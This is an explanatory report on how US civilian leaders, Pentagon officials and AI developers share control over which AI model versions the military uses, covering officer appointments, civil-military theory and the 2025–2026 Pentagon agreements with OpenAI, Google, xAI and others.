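# Who chooses the AI models the US military uses: developers, officials and elected civilians

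## How officers are appointed and how a model version enters military use

The United States military increasingly relies on artificial intelligence (AI) models built by private companies. These models take in text, images or other data and return answers, summaries, computer code or plans. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI train some of the most capable models, sell them mainly to civilian customers and release new versions several times a year. The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys access to them. It often does so through a platform partner, such as the cloud company Amazon Web Services or the integrator Palantir. The version an analyst or staff officer uses therefore depends partly on Pentagon officials and partly on the developer, the company that trained the model.

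This division of labor may affect civilian control, because elected civilians govern the American armed forces partly by deciding who leads them. The president nominates officers, the Senate confirms them, and the president can remove them from senior posts. If models take over some of officers' analysis and planning, a company that decides which versions exist and when to withdraw them might hold something like a share of that power. Whether it does depends on who makes each decision that brings a model version into service, and on how much choice civilians really have over officers, which is less than the constitutional text suggests.

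### How officers reach their rank

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*, the president nominates "Officers of the United States" and appoints them with the Senate's advice and consent. For "inferior" officers, Congress may by law leave the appointment to the president alone, to the courts or to the heads of departments. A Justice Department opinion counts commissioned military officers as officers of the United States and treats each promotion to a new grade as a separate appointment to a new office. A new job within the same grade usually requires no new appointment. In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that officers whom the president had already appointed with the Senate's consent needed no second appointment to serve as military judges. The appointment power therefore applies mainly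 to an officer's rank, and much less to the officer's daily duties.

Statutes add many rules to the Constitution's text on how officers are chosen. *Congress's Power over Military Offices*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that statutes regulate military appointments, promotions, assignments and removals, often far more than is normal for civil officials. Most promotions center on a selection board. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the civilian secretary of the service concerned (the secretary of the Navy, for example) appoints five or more officers of that service to the board, each senior in grade to the people under consideration. Members swear to act without prejudice or partiality and to consider the fitness of the candidates and the efficiency of the service. Nobody may sit on two successive boards for the same grade and category of officer. The law keeps the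 board's deliberations secret and bars their use as evidence.

Civilians give the board its guidelines, but the law limits how much they can pressure it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a brief on proposals for the annual defense policy act, officials with authority over a board may not reprimand its members over their recommendations or try to coerce them. In Just Security's *Can the Secretary of Defense Remove Admirals from a Promotion List?*, a former Navy lawyer says that one in twenty officers wins promotion to admiral.

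Under the U.S. Code, the service secretary first checks whether the board broke the law or departed from its guidelines. If it did, the secretary returns the report with a written explanation. If the board considered officers with experience on the Joint Staff or the corresponding qualification, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, himself an officer, also reviews the report. The service secretary then adds recommendations and sends it to the secretary of defense, who passes it to the president. The president may approve or disapprove the report. Until 1988 he could also modify it, but Congress deleted that word from the law. He may still remove individual names, as may the secretary and deputy secretary of defense for grades below one-star general or admiral. The section doesn't provide a way for any of them to add a name that the board left off.

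Senate confirmation is the last step, but not every promotion list requires it. According to MyNavyHR's *Promotion Board Approval Process*, lists from active-duty Navy boards for lieutenant commander through captain go to the Senate, while those from reserve boards for lieutenant commander and commander need only the deputy secretary's signature. Even for senior ranks, civilians usually approve the list as a group and seldom intervene over individuals, according to Fox News' *Pentagon cites 'meritocracy' as officer removals draw Democratic criticism*.

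For most of the officer corps, civilians approve lists that boards of officers have drawn up. Civilians have considerable influence because they decide who sits on each board, what it should look for and whether its list goes forward, but they do not usually pick the people. Comparing a developer's role in choosing models with a purely civilian choice of officers therefore uses a benchmark that does not exist.

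The most senior officers are selected differently. For three-star posts, service chiefs and service secretaries typically pick the candidates, the secretary of defense and the White House also play a part, and the procedure varies with the administration's preferences, according to Task & Purpose. Civilians have also recently intervened at lower ranks. ABC News' *Hegseth blocks promotion of several Navy officers to 1-star rank* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blocked several Navy officers whom a board had chosen for their first star. Just Security questioned whether he had the authority, since the statute reserves that step to the president.

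Removing an officer from a post follows different rules from striking a name off a promotion list. The Congressional Research Service notes that top officers such as the Joint Chiefs serve "at the pleasure of the President", so the president can replace them at his discretion. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court recently held that the president may also fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to Just Security's *How Congress Can Regulate Military Promotions After Trump v. Slaughter*, the decision limits what Congress can do to protect officials once they hold office, but leaves it free to regulate how officers are promoted. So far, Congress has mostly asked for information. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the executive to notify Congress of names struck from a board's report for reasons other than misconduct. Committee bills for fiscal 2027 would also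 require written notice within five days when certain generals or admirals leave their posts early.

### The Senate hold of 2023

In 2023, Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, showed how blunt the Senate's role can be by holding up military promotions for almost ten months. He was objecting to a Pentagon policy that covered travel expenses and gave leave to service members seeking abortions, rather than to the officers themselves. Bloomberg News' *Tuberville Ends Lengthy Blockade of Most US Military Promotions* (2023) explains that the Senate traditionally confirms such nominations by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. The Senate can instead vote on each nominee separately, but it has little time to do so when there are hundreds.

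By November the Pentagon counted 451 blocked service members, according to SAN's *Senate confirms remaining military promotions blocked by Sen. Tuberville*. On December 5 Tuberville released his holds on nominees up to three stars, and the Senate confirmed them the same day, according to USNI News' *Senate Confirms Hundreds of Military Noms After Tuberville Releases Holds* (2023). The White House's *Statement from President Joe Biden on Lift of Senator Tuberville's Blockade* (2023) gave the number as 425. The Senate confirmed the remaining eleven four-star nominees later that month. Tuberville won no change in the policy. According to Military.com's *Tuberville Blockade Finally Concludes with Confirmation of 11 Remaining Four-Star Generals* (2023), he gave way once it became clear that some Republican senators would join Democrats in temporarily changing the Senate's rules.

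The episode is evidence of both the power and the limits of civilian control. An elected official could stop hundreds of promotions, so Senate consent is more than a formality. But he blocked whole lists at once to bargain over a policy, and a hold can only delay the officers a board has recommended, not put forward different ones.

### Selection as one tool of control

The theory of civil-military relations addresses why selection should matter. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver of Duke University treats civilian leaders as principals and the military as their agent, terms economists use for an employer and an employee. The agent "works" when it does what the principal wants and "shirks" when it does something else. *Agency Theory*, a detailed assessment of the book, points out that even a military energetically pursuing its own policy is shirking if civilians wanted another one.

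Delegation creates two problems. The first, which economists call moral hazard, is that the principal can't easily tell whether the agent is doing the job as asked. The military, for example, advises civilians on threats and costs, and it can exaggerate either to avoid a mission it dislikes. The second, adverse selection, arises earlier, when the principal has to choose an agent without knowing how that agent will behave. The agent also has an incentive to look diligent. Feaver applies this to the choice of senior leaders, and adds that the sort of personality that does well in battle may be hard for civilians to direct.

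Screening and selection are one of six ways he lists for civilians to monitor the military. Civilians can also delegate less, for instance by writing the rules of engagement themselves, or reward good conduct with lighter supervision. They can rely on "fire alarms", which are outside parties such as the press, think tanks or a rival service that complain when something goes wrong. They can use "police patrols", which are audits, hearings and compulsory reports. They can also take back authority they have delegated. Selection is among the less intrusive of these tools because it gives civilians some idea of how an officer will behave before there is any behavior to inspect.

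Civilians who catch the military shirking can punish it through closer supervision, budget cuts, forced departure, military justice, or informal measures such as a public rebuke. Economists' standard models assume that a principal who catches an agent shirking will punish it. Feaver's main change is to drop that assumption. In his model, the military decides how to act partly by estimating whether civilians will catch it shirking and whether they will then punish it.

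In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington set out the older view that civilian control depends on the professionalism of officers who accept civilian authority in exchange for autonomy in their own field. Feaver agrees that such norms matter and counts honor among the military's preferences, alongside policy and autonomy. Later work gives culture a larger role. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article that the Foreign Policy Research Institute summarizes, argues that each of the four services interprets ambiguous policy through its own cultural logic, so the quality of compliance varies by service.

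In Feaver's theory, selection is only one of several tools of control, so civilians who lose some of their say in selecting AI models have not necessarily lost control if they can still monitor, punish and take authority back. Feaver also distinguishes between whether a job is done well and whether the right people made the decision. "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong," he writes, and one of his tests of civilian control is whether civilians decide which decisions to leave to others. By that test, an elected leader who knowingly leaves a technical choice to specialists keeps control of it, but one who learns afterwards that somebody else made the choice has lost some control, even if the choice was good.

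### What a model version consists of

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in the largest models, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a computer program shows the model huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as example answers, ratings of good and bad responses, and practice tasks. During fine-tuning, a developer usually teaches the model to follow instructions, write in a certain style and decline certain requests. After training, the weights don't change unless someone trains the model again.

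A working system includes more than weights. The operator normally gives the model standing instructions, which come before the user's request. Filters, often small models themselves, check inputs and outputs and can block either. For military purposes, a version is one trained set of weights together with these instructions and filters, and two versions with the same product name can behave differently.

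If a model declines to help plan an airstrike, the refusal may come from fine-tuning, a filter or a standing instruction. A refusal learned in fine-tuning is stored in the weights, so every copy of them carries it, and only more training will reliably remove it. Whoever runs the system can change a filter or a standing instruction without changing the weights. Usage terms, the part of a contract that specifies what a customer may do with a model, bind the customer but don't by themselves affect the output. A dispute over what a model "will not do" can be about any of these four, and a person with power over one may have none over the others.

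### Five decisions about one version

A model version starts with training, for which the developer's staff choose the data, the behavior to reward, the requests the model should refuse and when it is good enough. A government customer can pay for a special version or supply test questions, and it can fine-tune the model itself if it has access to the weights. But no official signs off on the training of an ordinary commercial model the way a service secretary does on a board's report.

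The developer also decides whether to release the version, meaning to offer it to customers. It may offer the version to everyone, to a few chosen customers or to nobody. It may sell the government a version it withholds from the public, or offer the public one it withholds from the government. A platform partner then decides whether to carry the version on its service. Unless the law compels a company to supply a version, the Pentagon can choose only among those that companies are willing to provide.

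A government official decides whether to allow a model version on a given network. For cloud services, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, first assesses a provider's service against a common security guide and grants a provisional authorization. The military organization that wants to use the service must then assess and authorize its own system. The provisional authorization shortens that work but does not replace it, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) explains to its customers.

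The guide sorts services into four impact levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, according to the sensitivity of the information they handle. FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reports that the numbering has gaps because the agency merged level 1 (public information) into level 2 and level 3 (less sensitive controlled unclassified information) into level 4. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information and information from national security systems, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret and requires dedicated infrastructure, according to *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* by the consultancy Coalfire. Top Secret networks are outside this scale and have their own approvals.

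Clearing a model for one level does not make it available at the next, so the military can be using different versions on different networks on the same day. Approval of a cloud also settles little about the model inside it. The DoD Cyber Exchange's *Cyber Exchange Current Cloud Service Providers 2025* (2025) lists authorizations for Amazon's government clouds at levels 4, 5 and 6, but those entries don't list models or versions. An official who relies on the cloud's authorization knows that the model's surroundings are secure, but needs a separate test to learn how this version answers a question about, say, a target list, and whether it answers the way the last one did.

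An update replaces a version in use with a later one, or changes its settings or filters. No single party makes this decision in every case. In a consumer product the developer often decides alone, and the user may notice only that the answers have changed. Business customers can often stay on a specific dated version until the developer withdraws it. On a closed network, someone has to bring in and install a new version, so officials have a chance to test or reject it.

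Either the developer or the government can end the military's use of a model version. A developer may retire a version, usually because a newer one makes better use of the same computers. A government official can withdraw the version's authorization, end the contract or exclude the developer from procurement on security grounds. The government has almost complete power to stop using a model, since no developer can make the Pentagon keep one. It has much less power to keep a model that the developer wants to retire, and how much depends on where the weights are stored.

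### Three ways of running a model

| Where the model runs | Who can put in a new version | What retirement by the developer means |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer, within the contract | Access ends |
| A government cloud | The developer or platform partner supplies it; officials may have to accept it | Depends on the contract and on the platform partner |
| Government computers, from weights the government holds | The government | The copy goes on working, without fixes or successors |

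When a model runs on the developer's servers, the military sends each request over a network and gets an answer back, and the weights never leave the company. The developer operates the filters, can see at least some of the traffic unless the contract forbids it, and can change or cut off the service within minutes. A contract can require notice or a fixed version, but the government does not have the model, so its recourse if the company breaks the contract is a legal claim. This may be acceptable for routine unclassified work, since the military rents a good deal of other software on the same terms.

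In a government cloud, a copy of the weights sits in a data center reserved for official use, typically operated by a company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)* describes the provisional authorization that allows such a company to host military work. Three parties then share control: the developer, which still owns the weights; the platform partner, which runs the machines; and officials, who decide what comes onto the network. On a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet, the developer can't alter the copy remotely, though it may still have cleared staff who maintain the system or a contractual right to approve changes. How much control Anthropic kept over Claude Gov, its line of models for national security customers, depends on these details, which the term "government cloud" doesn't specify.

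The government has the most control when it holds the weights and runs them on its own machines. It can license them from a developer or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. Within the terms of the license, it can then freeze a version for years, test it as long as it likes, fine-tune it and choose its own filters. But the government must provide the computers and staff to run the model, it gets no fixes once the developer stops supporting it, and a frozen version can fall far behind newer models within a year.

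Even when a military holds a model's weights, someone at a company has already decided what the model learned and whether to release it. The military can keep, alter or discard the model, but to make those decisions itself, it would have to train its own model from scratch.

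## The Pentagon's 2025 and 2026 agreements with AI developers

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes with their models, and in 2026 it made further agreements to run commercial models on classified networks. The wording of these agreements largely determines whether officials can refuse an update and whether a developer can change a filter without asking. Little of that wording is public, though OpenAI has published some of its clauses and journalists have described some of Google's. The most detailed source on the 2025 agreements is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). For that article, the news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

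### The four awards of 2025

On June 16, 2025, the Pentagon announced an agreement worth up to $200 million between OpenAI and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The Pentagon had created CDAO in 2022 by merging several earlier AI efforts. On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million.

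The government initially committed far less than the $200 million ceiling. The Pentagon set aside $1,999,998 in research funds for Google, or 1 percent of the ceiling, according to its notice, which is reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). OpenAI's notice gave the same figure. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the entry for OpenAI's agreement in a commercial database of federal contracts, still listed a total of about $2 million in March 2026, though such records can lag behind the contract. Breaking Defense pointed out that even the full $200 million would have been only 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. The Pentagon therefore had little power to steer OpenAI through money alone.

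Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement, and *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reported the same term for all four companies. But the Pentagon estimated in its notices for OpenAI and Google that the work would finish in July 2026, after about one year. According to the database entry for OpenAI, an amendment moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027, which explains at least part of the difference.

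In their contracts, all four companies agreed to build prototypes of tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses listed in the documents ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". CDAO particularly wanted "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. According to The Intercept, these prototypes became the basis for the AI tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

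Under the contracts, the companies agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models and to comment on its strategy for adopting AI. In return, they could receive test data for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats, to inform the "development / release of technologies". The contracts also mention "iterative refinement" of the models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. These terms give the Pentagon some influence, though only advisory, over training and release, which developers otherwise control almost entirely. A company that hears what the military needs may train its next model differently, but the terms that The Intercept quotes don't require it to do so or give officials a vote on the result.

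Officials also depend on the companies to forecast the risks of their next models, which the contracts require each developer to do so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains more broadly that industry leaders are taking on a policymaking role in the acquisition, testing and oversight of products in which they have a financial stake. Some dependence is hard to avoid, since only the developer knows what it is training. Officials can still test a finished version themselves, so Khlaaf's objection matters most if they accept a developer's forecast instead of doing so.

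In 2025 OpenAI's own rules also limited how the military could use its models. OpenAI said in its announcement that all uses must be consistent with its usage policies, and a company official told Breaking Defense that these policies prohibited using its technology to develop or use weapons. Developers write their own usage policies and can usually revise them, so OpenAI had considerable power over the terms of use, at least on paper. It gave up much of that power eight months later.

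An award did not put a model into service, either. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its department-wide portal for unclassified work, in December 2025. Models from two of the four developers, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, joined Google's Gemini there on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. That was more than a year after the awards. Some military users could reach these models earlier by other routes. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that all three were available on unclassified systems.

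### What an "other transaction" leaves out

The four awards are "other transaction agreements", which are neither ordinary procurement contracts nor grants. Congress lets the Pentagon use them partly to attract companies that would find the usual rules too burdensome. Those rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which prescribes how agencies run competitions and supplies standard clauses on matters such as payment, changes and termination. The regulation does not cover other transaction agreements, so the parties negotiate most of these terms themselves.

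These agreements are also harder for outsiders to follow. Jack Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts, notes that agencies do not have to disclose them on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site. According to HigherGov, OpenAI's agreement is also exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, the rules for how large contractors calculate what they charge the government.

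Although OpenAI's agreement was exempt from the regulation, HigherGov lists it as competed through a general call for proposals. The listing does not give the number of bidders. The law allows an agency to follow a successful prototype with a production agreement without holding a second competition, so the early choice of four companies could shape what the military uses for years.

OpenAI reached classified networks through a February 2026 amendment to its prototype agreement from summer 2025. The Intercept obtained the amendment. As the project went on, officials also added items to the list of what the companies would deliver. The government blacked out the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

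Of the subjects left to negotiation, intellectual property may matter most for control over model versions. A customer that wants to repair or upgrade a system without its maker needs the legal right to do so, and usually the technical materials as well. In August 2025, a month after the awards, the Pentagon issued guidance on how its buyers can secure the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their life, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). Officials therefore knew of the problem, but whether they obtained any such rights from the four developers is not public. An ordinary procurement contract would have given the negotiators standard clauses to start from, though it would not have settled the matter automatically.

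### Who approved the awards

President Trump is the only elected official in the chain of command above these agreements. The Senate confirmed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. HigherGov lists Michael's office as the awarding organization for OpenAI's agreement. Doug Matty, who led CDAO in July 2025, did not need Senate confirmation for his post. CDAO said it made the awards under its own acquisition authority, and its announcement quotes no official above Matty. According to the database entry for OpenAI's award, a civilian employee approved the record, but that person may not have signed the agreement.

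Neither the president nor the Senate has to approve each of these agreements. Congress passed the law that permits them and provided the research money, but did not vote on the suppliers. Elected civilians therefore had a smaller formal role in choosing these companies than they have in promoting a Navy captain, whose name goes to the president and then to the Senate.

This distance is normal in defense procurement, where senior civilians rarely choose suppliers in person. In Feaver's terms, they have delegated the decision, and they keep control if they know what they have delegated and can take it back. In 2026 they took much of it back. Once the subject was classified networks, Michael dealt directly with the heads of AI companies and Hegseth himself acted against Anthropic. No comparable body of officials stands between the developer and its models. The company's executives decide what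 to train and release, and no civilian leader appoints or confirms those executives.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

In mid-February 2026, Claude was the only one of these models available on the military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, Axios reported. Later that month, the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down over limits on how the military could use Claude. On February 27, OpenAI signed an amendment allowing the military to use its models on classified networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

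OpenAI published its account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the next day. It says that the models run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those on a drone), but it does not say which cloud. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted at the time that OpenAI's models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, although the company had just announced a partnership with Amazon.

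OpenAI also says that it runs the "safety stack", its name for the filters and other safeguards around the model, and has "full discretion" over them. It says it can also update the filters, which it calls classifiers. It promises not to supply models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". According to The Intercept, the amendment allows the company's engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field of warfare.

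These terms leave a good deal of control with the developer. If a classifier blocks an analyst's request, OpenAI decides whether to loosen it. OpenAI's account suggests that it can also tighten a classifier it thinks is too weak without asking, which would leave the military with a system that refuses more than before. OpenAI presents this as a protection against misuse, because a company that runs its own classifiers can check whether the customer is keeping to the agreement. But a commander who has planned around a particular tool may see the same discretion as a risk.

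The published terms on use are much more favorable to the government. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI lists mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions as prohibited uses. But the contract language it published bans independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes its own policy. The Intercept concludes that the agreement allows any use the government considers legal.

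OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. One cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version, but the clause on human control has no date. OpenAI also argues that an autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which a cloud-only agreement does not allow. Requiring the model to run in the cloud therefore also restricts its use, perhaps more firmly than the contract's wording does, because officials can't get around it by reinterpreting a policy.

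After public criticism, Altman approached Michael about stronger language on surveillance, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On March 2, OpenAI published additions that bar the intentional use of its system to surveil Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data. It also said the Pentagon had assured it that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. Axios reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new wording. A company executive and a Senate-confirmed official thus revised the terms within days, without a vote in Congress.

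Several important terms remain secret. The government completely blacked out a section of the February 27 amendment titled "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google or xAI, but those documents don't include the two companies' agreements for classified networks, so they offer little evidence of how the later deals differ. OpenAI's account covers updates to classifiers but not who must approve replacing the model itself. The published text is consistent with two readings of "full discretion" over safeguards. The company may choose what to offer while officials keep the right to accept or reject a new version on their network, or officials may have to take what the company supplies.

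### The dispute over refusals

The Pentagon also tried to influence how OpenAI's models behave. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), an updated version of the contract, numbered P00003, called for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document dated February 6, both sides approved an expanded P00003.

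OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. It says that the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said it was not the final text. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Neither side has released the correct version.

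There is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI accepted the clause, but strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted it, because OpenAI's own denial depends on the Pentagon having wanted it. Officials wanted both permission to use the model and a model that would seldom decline, which could mean different training as well as looser filters. If OpenAI's account is right, the company refused this request and still got the contract. The February 27 version contains the same heading on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

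Whichever version is correct, Khlaaf objects that private companies are making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including which guardrails limit a state's military use of AI. OpenAI has since described its role more modestly. In principles published in July 2026, it said that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The principles also repeat the three prohibitions.

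A company that keeps control of its safeguards may still know little about how the military uses its model. The Intercept reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. OpenAI says its classifiers will let it independently verify that the military stays within the company's limits. A classifier can check a request for a list of buildings and the model's answer, but it can't detect what an officer later does with the list.

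### Google's agreement

Google reached an agreement for classified work in late April 2026. The text is not public, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the technology news site The Information, whose report other outlets repeated. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that a source familiar with the agreement confirmed that it allows "all lawful use". The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a Google statement that the company provides "AI services and infrastructure" for both classified and unclassified projects. The statement does not specify which models are involved or whose computers they run on.

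Google's reported terms on safeguards are nearly the reverse of OpenAI's. Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the agreement contains some language about oversight but gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Critics say this makes the guardrails largely symbolic. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that, hours before the news came out, more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse this kind of classified military work.

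Google's staff would presumably still make the changes, since they know the system, but officials could tell them to. This moves power over one layer of the product from the developer to the government. The reports mention settings and filters but not retraining, so refusals that Gemini learned in fine-tuning may be outside the agreement. The reports also leave unclear whether Google must get approval before it installs a newer Gemini, and how long it must keep supporting an older one.

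### The eight companies announced on May 1

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX to put their AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). SpaceX was on the list because it now includes xAI. The Pentagon had already made a separate deal in February to run xAI's Grok on classified systems (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*), but the deal's terms on safeguards and updates are not public. Anthropic was not on the list (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026).

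The eight companies do different jobs. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX develop large models, while Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle matter here mainly because their clouds can host models from several developers. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run these models and also publishes models of its own. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released a model before the announcement. A single set of terms on updates is unlikely to suit all eight. For example, a cloud company can promise to keep a version of a model running, but its ability to do so may depend on its own contract with the developer.

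Almost none of the terms are public. In a letter to Hegseth on July 6, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had told Congress only that the agreements allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. The networks are at Impact Level 6, for information up to Secret, and "Impact Level 7", a label that is not on the public guide's scale and apparently refers to more sensitive networks. Warren requested the full text and asked whether all eight companies had accepted identical language and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She also asked why the Pentagon had selected Reflection, how it chooses a model for a given task, and what tests it runs to compare models from different companies.

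If Senator Warren has to ask these questions, she can't easily monitor the agreements. Her letter is weaker evidence of what the contracts contain, because she opposes the Pentagon's policy and could not obtain the terms, which may be stricter than she feared. But she also asks about selection and testing, and officials' power to admit or reject a model means little unless they make those decisions well.

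The Pentagon argues that having many suppliers protects it from "vendor lock", or dependence on one company. This is a serious argument, because even if an agreement gives a developer discretion over its safeguards, officials who dislike the result can move the work to another company's model, provided that it is already on the same network and does the job well enough. The threat of losing work may also make a developer more accommodating. Warren objects to such pressure because she suspects that the Pentagon used the new agreements to press Anthropic to drop its limits on use. Competition gives officials more power to choose among models, but it doesn't ensure that the version they prefer today will still be available next year.

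### The terms compared

| Agreement | Where the model runs | Who maintains the safeguards | Who may change them | Must the government approve an update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four prototype awards, June and July 2025 | No single location announced | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| xAI, February 2026 | Classified systems; details not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Cloud only; no field devices | OpenAI | OpenAI, with "full discretion" | Not stated; OpenAI says it updates its classifiers |
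| Google, April 2026 | Classified networks; whose computers is not public | Google, according to press reports | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | Not public |
| Eight companies, May 1, 2026 | Networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The OpenAI row relies on the company's own description of its contract, and OpenAI had reason to stress its control when many people were accusing it of giving in to the Pentagon. The Google row relies mainly on one news report. The May agreements may also have replaced both companies' earlier terms, which Warren asked about.

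The public record doesn't establish who decides on model updates under any of the agreements. Officials can probably keep a new version off a closed network even without an explicit right to do so. To keep an old version in service, they would need either a contract term providing for it or both the model's weights and the right to keep using them.

OpenAI says the Pentagon also plans a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security challenges. The group could give officials early warning when a new version of a model is coming or an old one is being retired. But as OpenAI describes it, the group is for discussion, and companies don't need its permission to change a model.

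The Pentagon has since begun to ask for more information when it buys language models. On October 20, 2026, its contracting policy office issued templates to enforce the administration's rules on "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Under the White House memo behind the templates, a seller that did not develop the model may have to disclose the controls it has added, including fine-tuning, filters and standing instructions. With that information, a buyer could tell which company is responsible for a refusal. But the memo does not apply to national security systems, which include classified military networks. It only encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

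## The January 2026 order to field new models within 30 days

The public parts of the Pentagon's agreements do not settle who approves an update, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already decided how quickly updates should arrive. In a six-page memorandum on AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026, he said he wanted the military to be able to use a new model within 30 days of its public release (Department of War, 2026). A Senate-confirmed civilian set this deadline, but each developer determines when the 30 days begin by choosing a release date.

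### What Hegseth ordered

The Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old," Hegseth wrote in the memorandum. He directed CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to arrange a schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". (The Pentagon renamed CDAO the Superintelligence Office in November 2026 without changing its mission, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*.)

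The order requires CDAO to make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days, but it does not require officials to accept a version that performs badly. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* overstates the order by describing it as a mandate to deploy the models within that time.

Hegseth also left the key terms undefined. "Latest models" may cover only a developer's most capable model, or its cheaper ones as well. "Public release" may mean a preview for selected customers or general sale. If a developer builds a version only for the government, there is no public release from which to count the 30 days.

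Hegseth made fielding new models within 30 days "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition", so officials who compare suppliers must give weight to how fast each one can deliver updates, and a developer with a better model could lose to one that delivers faster. His only other primary criterion was a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity", which CDAO had to establish within 90 days. Accuracy on military tasks does not have the same status, although he told CDAO to measure "mission impact" once systems are in use. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects buyers to pay more attention to update schedules, observed performance and a company's willingness to support any lawful use.

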